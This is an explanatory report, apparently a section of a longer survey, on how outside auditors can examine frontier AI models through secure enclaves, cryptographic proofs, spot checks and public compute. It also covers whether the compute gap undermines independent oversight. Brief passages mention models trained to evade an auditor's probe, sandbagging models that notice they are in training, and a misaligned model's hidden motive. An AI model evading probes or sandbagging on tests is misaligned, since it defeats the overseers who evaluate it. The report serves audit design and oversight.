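A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it destroys when the enclave stops. It also signs a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software it is running. Before sending in the test and the weights, the auditor and the developer each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they approved. This step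 is called attestation.

This protects the auditor as well as the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without such protection it is hard to trust an evaluation's independence or results. For example, a developer that saw the texts used to build an auditor's probe could train its next model to evade the probe.

In the first trials, in 2024, the UK institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tested GPT-2, a small public model used in place of a secret one, on only five biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the run took under two hours after setup.

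In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with confidential prompts in an enclave with a single H100. The pilot showed that an enclave can protect a closed model's weights. It did not show that an enclave can support a white-box audit, because the testers received the model's replies but no activations. Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google and AVERI, found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

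A separate test did read activations, but from an open model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used vLLM-Lens inside enclaves to inspect GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s. The design lets an auditor capture activations, steer the model, calculate gradients for an input and see which experts process each token. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service used in the test.

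Encryption added 33% to 38% to the running time, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use. Normally the software records the hundreds of operations needed for one token and replays them with a single command. Hooks don't run during a replay, so vLLM-Lens turns the recording off and sends every operation separately. Encryption adds time to each message between the processor and the GPU, so sending more messages increases the overhead.

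In one set of timings, hooks and encryption made a job take almost five times as long, 2.168 seconds instead of 0.445. An audit can usually tolerate this slowdown. Even at a fifth of its normal speed, one H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model would read the 3,000 transcripts in about 45 minutes.

### Cryptographic proofs

An enclave's guarantees rely on the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this reliance by showing mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing its secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which hides them but prevents the developer from changing them later. The developer then runs the test and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the stated result.

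*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version for small image classifiers and film recommenders. The developer proves that the committed weights came from training on a committed dataset, then answers audit questions about the weights or the data. Checking whether a recommender was suppressing a film cost $0.42 or $10.59, depending on the precision required. For $108, the developer could prove that no training image closely resembled a copyright holder's picture. This audit compared features that a network had extracted from the images, so it was a proof about model internals. But the method reveals the model's architecture and can't detect whether someone tampered with the training data before the developer committed to it.

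At first, proof systems could not handle language models. Even in April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive". Two systems have since handled models at least that large. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token.

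The table also includes *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and a measurement that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports for the older zkLLM system.

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Small image classifier | 48 to 328 seconds for one training step on one image | Yes |
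| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | Yes |

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so proving 1.5 million tokens would cost about $23. Each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs leak enough to reveal them, so Solberg intends the system for open-weight models.

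These systems prove what a model wrote or how well it predicted a text, but they don't prove a probe's score. Adding it should take little extra work, because each proof already covers the calculations in the model's layers.

The proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version and the original had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of texts. The proofs describe the model customers use only if the developer serves them the whole-number version.

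### Leaks, and the techniques that survive

Every kind of access can leak something. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium even for ordinary queries, because someone can train an imitation on the replies. They rate it as high for read access to internals, but that category includes both activations and weights, and the rating mainly reflects the risk that someone copies the weights. They give no separate rating for an auditor who receives only scores.

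Limiting how much data can leave firmly protects the weights against copying. If the filter lets out 100 MB per session, removing Llama 3.3 70B's 140 GB of weights would take 1,400 sessions, even if the auditor's program disguised them as results. The limit does not protect small secrets, such as how many numbers are in each of the model's activation vectors. A developer could hide that by compressing every vector to 256 numbers. An auditor can also estimate the model's size from the number of GPUs. Free text, such as an activation explainer's descriptions, is harder to filter than numbers because it could contain almost any information.

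The next table shows what each technique needs. The sizes assume the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B and, where the number of transcripts matters, the same 3,000 transcripts.

| Technique | Work beside the model | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Read one layer | 6 KB of scores, or 49 MB of averaged activations |
| Logit lens | Read one layer and apply the output matrix | About 60 MB for ten words per token |
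| Steering | Add a vector while the model writes | The replies |
| Ready-made SAE or explainer | Run the tool on the activations | Feature numbers or descriptions |
| Training a new SAE | Produce 8 billion activations | About 131 TB, unless the training also happens there |
| One-example fine-tuning or noise test | Change the weights of a copy | A few test scores |

These restrictions barely affect probes. They severely limit SAE training, because the activations for one layer take up more than 900 times as much space as the weights. The developer would have to provide a finished SAE or let the auditor train one on the developer's machines.

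Fine-tuning and noise tests send out very little data but need write access, which Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest kind. Someone with write access could remove a model's safety training or plant a backdoor. The danger is much smaller if the auditor changes a temporary copy, sees only its test scores and cannot read its replies. Pour Demain's four kinds of access do not include fine-tuning, so an auditor who wants to use fine-tuning to look for sandbagging would need to ask for it separately.

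Restrictions also make it harder to look for flaws the auditor has not thought of. If the developer takes a day to review each new program, an auditor with three working weeks gets at most 15 attempts. The developer and auditor could avoid most of this delay by agreeing at the start on a set of approved functions that the auditor can apply to any text.

### Checking that it is the right model

A dishonest developer could let the auditor inspect a different model from the one customers use. Attestation identifies the software but not the model, so the approved program must also calculate a fingerprint of the weights when it loads them. The auditor then knows which weights the test used, but not whether customers get the same ones.

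The developer could show that customers get the inspected model by serving them from enclaves too. An auditor could then compare the inspected model's fingerprint with the served model's. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for such a service, which can protect users' data, the model's weights or both. Alternatively, the auditor could buy replies through ordinary accounts and ask for proofs of a random few. A developer that used other weights could not supply them. At Sable's cost, proving one reply in 1,000 would add 4% to 5% to the computing bill. Without either method, the auditor can only compare the inspected model's replies with the public service's, which can differ even when the weights are the same because of system prompts or safety filters.

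In the protocol by Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. An auditor using an enclave could require the same order. The fingerprint goes out of date whenever the developer updates the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove that particular tests ran at regular intervals during training.

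Even if the weights are genuine, the developer's code could pass false activations to the auditor's program. Reviewing the code would prevent this, but a full review can be hard, as the Gemini pilot shows. The plan was to let Google hide parts of its code as long as those parts used only approved functions that could not send data out. But Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace, so some of the code went unchecked, which AVERI accepted.

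*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a spot check that needs little compute. The developer commits to every activation in a run, then reveals a few of them together with the weights that connect them, and the auditor recomputes those steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the auditor's check took about 12. Each check discloses about 3.4 MB, including some weights, and a small sample could miss an alteration that affects only a few numbers.

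Enclaves also assume that the operator of the machines and the manufacturer of the chips are not colluding against the auditor. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and provided the software that verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Google's verification software required more trust in Google. The owner of a machine can also tamper with it physically, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the H100's stated protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Running the enclave in a data centre that belongs to neither side would reduce both concerns.

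### Who pays for the computation

When an auditor works on site or through a remote interface, the developer normally provides the computers. The auditor then needs almost no computing budget, but the developer decides how many GPUs are available and when. An auditor who depends on the developer's computers should have a minimum number of GPU-hours written into the contract.

Either the auditor or the developer can pay for an enclave. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, whoever launches the enclave gains only the ability to turn it off. An auditor can often afford to launch one. Eight H200s, enough for the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.1, would cost about $600 a day at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The developer would have to agree to load its weights onto machines the auditor rents, with only the enclave protecting them.

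The developer has to do the heavy computation for a proof, because only the holder of the weights can produce one. Checking a proof takes under a minute on one ordinary processor core with Sable, and less than half a second with the system by Liang and colleagues. Anyone can repeat the check later, including a regulator or a second auditor with no GPUs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) therefore recommends full proofs for occasional audits that others may need to verify, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware.

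## Whether the gap in computing power undermines independent oversight

An auditor who works on the developer's machines, or who waits for the developer to produce a proof, depends on the audited company for computing power. A sceptic could argue that this makes outside oversight of the largest models independent in name only:

1. Good evidence about a leading model takes computing power on the developer's scale.
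2. Outside auditors will not have that much.
3. Auditors have to take on trust whatever they cannot run themselves.
4. Their oversight is therefore not independent.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes US Representative Jay Obernolte's similar concern that advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

The gap in computing power is real, but the argument that it undermines independent oversight also relies on claims about evidence and trust that hold only for some kinds of audit.

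### The size of the gap

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many H100 GPUs' worth of compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are rough, with a 90% range for OpenAI of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

The table compares them with public budgets for testing and research. It converts each body's budget into the number of H100s that the whole sum could rent for a year at $3 an hour. These numbers are upper limits, because the bodies also have to pay staff.

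| Organisation or programme | Basis | H100s running all year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Estimated use, December 2025 | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Estimated use, December 2025 | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | Estimated use, December 2025 | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Estimated use, December 2025 | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | Estimated use, December 2025 | 615,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | At most 3,300 |
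| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million a year | At most 380 |
| Alignment Project, largest award of cloud credits | £5 million | At most 250 |

OpenAI's computers provide 2,000 GPU-hours, the whole budget of an auditor with four GPUs for three weeks, every four seconds.

The UK institute is better equipped than its row suggests. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its total government backing at £360 million, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds another £120 million. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, a fund the UK government announced with over £15 million. According to the news site DIGIT, outside researchers can apply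 for grants of up to £1 million and cloud credits of up to £5 million.

The US centre has much less. In June 2026, a House committee backed a bill to give it $20 million a year. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, 500 times what Obernolte proposed.

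Other developers spend on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's stock market filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Figures for METR and Apollo Research, which are not government bodies, are harder to find.

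The gap may also be growing. OpenAI's compute increased about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The UK's technology ministry (DSIT, 2026) plans to expand the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and small companies free computing time, at least twentyfold by 2030.

But total compute overstates the developers' advantage in testing. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and much of the rest went to research and training. Developers publish little about how much compute goes to safety work. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the newspaper columnist Olson (2026) compares the money going into safety roles to a "rounding error" next to spending on more powerful systems, but this is a rough estimate based on staffing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its compute, which would replace such estimates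 with data.

### Evidence that takes few GPUs

A developer needs more than a million GPUs to train models and serve customers. An auditor does neither, so the useful comparison is between the compute the auditor has and the compute the test requires.

Many tests that use a model's internals, such as fitting a probe or fine-tuning on one example, take only minutes. A developer with 400,000 times as many GPUs as an auditor could run these tests on far more transcripts, but would get much the same result as the auditor on any given transcript.

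A more powerful detector improves results only slightly. When Goyal and colleagues made their lie-detection probes 25 times larger, the average AUROC rose by 0.023 on the kind of lie used in training and by 0.030 on new kinds. Both gains are far smaller than the gain from access to a hidden layer.

Some inspections are too large for four GPUs but tiny by a developer's standards. At $3 per GPU-hour, the computing for Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoders would cost at least $130,000, or 0.15% of the UK institute's annual funding. OpenAI's computers could do the same work in about a minute and a half.

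### Where a small budget runs out

An auditor with four GPUs is most clearly short of compute when training an activation explainer for a new model. Training an activation oracle for a dense trillion-parameter model would leave too little compute to repeat a failed run.

Reinforcement learning can use up the budget even faster. An auditor might need it to find out how well a model could do a task for which nobody has written good solutions. Suppose the model makes a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, and has 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2. Writing the attempts and training on them takes about

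$$(2+6) \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{10} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

or 1,800 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. Real runs would take longer, because generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than reading it.

A broad search with AI agents can take even more computing power. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with free credits worth about $300 for each transcript its agents read. OpenAI limited the agents to 400 million tokens a minute. Reading at that rate with a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B would take about 2,300 H100s, most of what the UK institute could rent with its whole annual budget.

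Examining agent runs can cost much more than producing them. Suppose an auditor runs Llama 3.3 70B as an agent 3,000 times, and each run takes 5 million tokens. Processing the tokens once takes about 1,500 H100-hours, and attention over a 100,000-token context roughly doubles that, so the runs cost about $9,000 at $3 an hour. Having commercial models read the results as thoroughly as METR's agents did would cost around $900,000. A probe that runs alongside the agent could reduce the reading cost by flagging which runs to read closely, provided it doesn't miss the important ones.

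### How rare a failure testing can rule out

Compute also limits what an auditor can conclude from tests that find nothing. If a model fails in a share $p$ of uses, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ random runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

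With 3,000 clean runs, the limit is about 0.1%.

The table shows how the cost of running the model grows, again for Llama 3.3 70B at 40% of peak speed. Judging the replies would add to that cost.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures still possible in a billion uses | H100-hours, 500-token conversations | H100-hours, 5-million-token agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
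| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 150 | 3 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 150,000 | 3 billion |

A four-GPU auditor can test enough short conversations to put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, but even 3,000 long agent runs would exceed its budget. OpenAI could complete 3 million of these runs in under two hours if it stopped all other computing. But 3 billion would occupy all its computers for more than two months, so even a developer cannot rule out very rare agent failures by random testing.

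The developer also has an advantage in data. The calculation holds only if the test inputs resemble real use. The developer has records of real use, while the auditor has to buy test inputs or invent them, and more GPUs would not make invented inputs more realistic.

A targeted search can also find flaws that random testing would almost never reach. The AuditBench investigator did this by having a model write the user's messages, which took little compute but required a form of access that ordinary customers usually lack.

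### Checking work that the auditor cannot run

An auditor who lacks the compute for a large test can specify it and have the developer run it. This does not have to mean trusting the results. The auditor can rerun a random sample and compare. If the developer has falsified a share $f$ of the results, the chance that $k$ random checks miss all the false ones is

$$(1-f)^k$$

If 5% of the results are falsified, an auditor who checks 59 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified result. This holds whether the full test had 3,000 runs or 3 million, so the number of checks does not have to grow with the size of the test.

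Spot checks are much less likely to catch a small lie, though. A developer who wants to hide a dangerous failure may need to change only one result. If one of 3,000 results is false, 59 checks have only a 2% chance of finding it. An auditor who needs certainty about every result has to rerun them all or ask for cryptographic proofs, which still take the developer many times as much computation as running the model.

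A developer could also cheat by repeating a prompt until the model happens to give a harmless reply. Because the model did produce that reply, its log-probabilities would look right to an auditor who checked them. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the random seeds in advance and requiring the developer to use them. The check then needs software that gives the same output on the developer's and the auditor's machines, because small rounding differences can change a reply.

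The auditor still needs some access to the model to rerun anything, and has to know that it is the right one. The auditor must also choose the tests, because a developer who chooses them can report every result honestly and still hide a flaw. Brundage and colleagues therefore say that auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the company's.

When auditors cannot run a computation themselves, they have to trust only the parts of it that they can neither choose nor check. More GPUs would help with only some of those parts.

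### What runs short first

With closed models, lack of access usually limits auditors before lack of compute does. METR's investigators at OpenAI had plenty of computing power but could not question the main model, and more credits would not have changed that.

Once an auditor has the weights, a lack of staff time is more likely than a lack of compute to limit the audit. The blue team in the UK sandbagging game had full access to the weights but ran out of time before completing some of the most informative training runs.

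Knowledge of how the developer trained the model can also matter more than compute. Searching the training documents revealed the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5's motive without a compute-intensive explainer. Auditors need details such as the usual system prompt to keep a sandbagging model from noticing that it is in training, and extra fine-tuning cannot reliably replace those details.

Auditors depend on the developer's tools partly because they lack compute. An auditor with more GPUs could train an explainer independently, but for a closed model, the auditor would first need the model's activations.

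Compute could become the main limit on how much an outside team could examine if developers granted deep access and AI agents did most of the reading. A team that uses agents to read transcripts, write tests and follow up leads needs fewer staff hours and more tokens. METR already worked this way during its six days at OpenAI.

Auditors also have to keep up with new model versions. Brundage and colleagues argue that findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Repeating a 2,000-GPU-hour audit every month would cost about $72,000 a year at $3 an hour. Most institutions can afford that, but finding people to interpret twelve sets of results may be harder.

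### Embedded, independent and public auditors

Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger group of outside auditors who are more independent but have less access. Public bodies with their own computers are a third possibility. All three options reduce some forms of dependence on the developer but not others.

Embedded auditors can use the company's GPUs, tools and documents, so they come closest to closing every gap. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, though it wants other measures to apply across the industry. But a company that grants access voluntarily can end it. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The only outside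 investigation therefore depended on OpenAI's invitation.

Having only a few such auditors creates another risk. In autumn 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, and its staff began working inside the company. Their familiarity with Anthropic should help them notice problems, but a blind spot in METR's methods could affect all three kinds of work.

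A larger group of independent auditors is less likely to share one blind spot. Suppose an embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a flaw and an outside auditor has only a 10% chance. If their successes were unrelated, nine outside auditors would together have a 61% chance. In practice, they would often try similar methods, so the true figure would be lower. Adding more auditors does not help if the flaw is visible only in an unreleased model or in activations that none of them can see. Using many auditors works best for open-weight models, where anyone can inspect what the developer has released.

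Public bodies can buy their own compute and don't need the developer as a customer, but they still depend on the developer for access to models before release. The UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. Anthropic later declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

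A public body may also lack independence from its government. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the US centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The centre recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to change or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. More compute would help the centre run tests, but outsiders would learn little from those tests unless it published the results.

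Embedded auditors currently have the best access to the internals of closed models. Their conclusions would be easier to trust if a public body could repeat a sample of the work on its own machines, and if other auditors could test the released model freely. Auditors don't need to match the developer's computing power for any of this, but they do need a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

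### What each remedy does to independence

Free credits are the quickest way to give an auditor more compute. They also let the developer decide how much the auditor can do, and may let the developer see what the auditor is running. In METR's case, the investigators used OpenAI models to read transcripts of OpenAI agents. If the models and the agents tended to classify the same behaviour as acceptable, the investigators could have missed it. Rereading a sample with another company's model would be a useful check, if the developer allowed the auditor to share the transcripts.

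Such credits can be worth large sums. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to the UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, about three times the AI Security Institute's annual funding. The lab is meant to detect biological threats, so the credits do not pay for an audit of either company. An auditor that relied on similar support would struggle without it. A fixed amount of credits, granted before the audit begins and available whatever the auditor finds, would give the developer less influence.

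Public computing removes that influence, at least for open models. A US House committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing programme that started as a pilot in 2024. But a public computer is of limited use for auditing a closed model unless the model's developer lets the weights or saved activations leave its own systems, or agrees to load them into a secure enclave on the public computer.

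Auditors would also have to compete with other users for computing time. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups submitted over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. A 2,000-hour audit would use less than 1% of the average request, which was about 335,000 hours. Reserving a small share for audits would therefore take little computing time from other users.

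Released tools, such as sparse autoencoders and explainers, let an auditor skip the training that takes the most compute. The auditor then depends on the developer's choices about what the tools cover, though testing the tools on a planted flaw can reveal some gaps in that coverage.

When the developer runs jobs that the auditor has specified, the auditor chooses the questions but not when the jobs run. The largest companies could guarantee the auditor enough GPU-hours by setting aside almost none of their computing capacity. One thousandth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1,740 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 7,000 four-GPU audits a year.

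None of these remedies settles who pays the auditor's staff. If the developer does, an auditor who tests thoroughly may lose business to one who charges less and finds fewer problems. A practising auditor similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also propose standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. To enforce quality, they suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the non-profit body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its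 standards.
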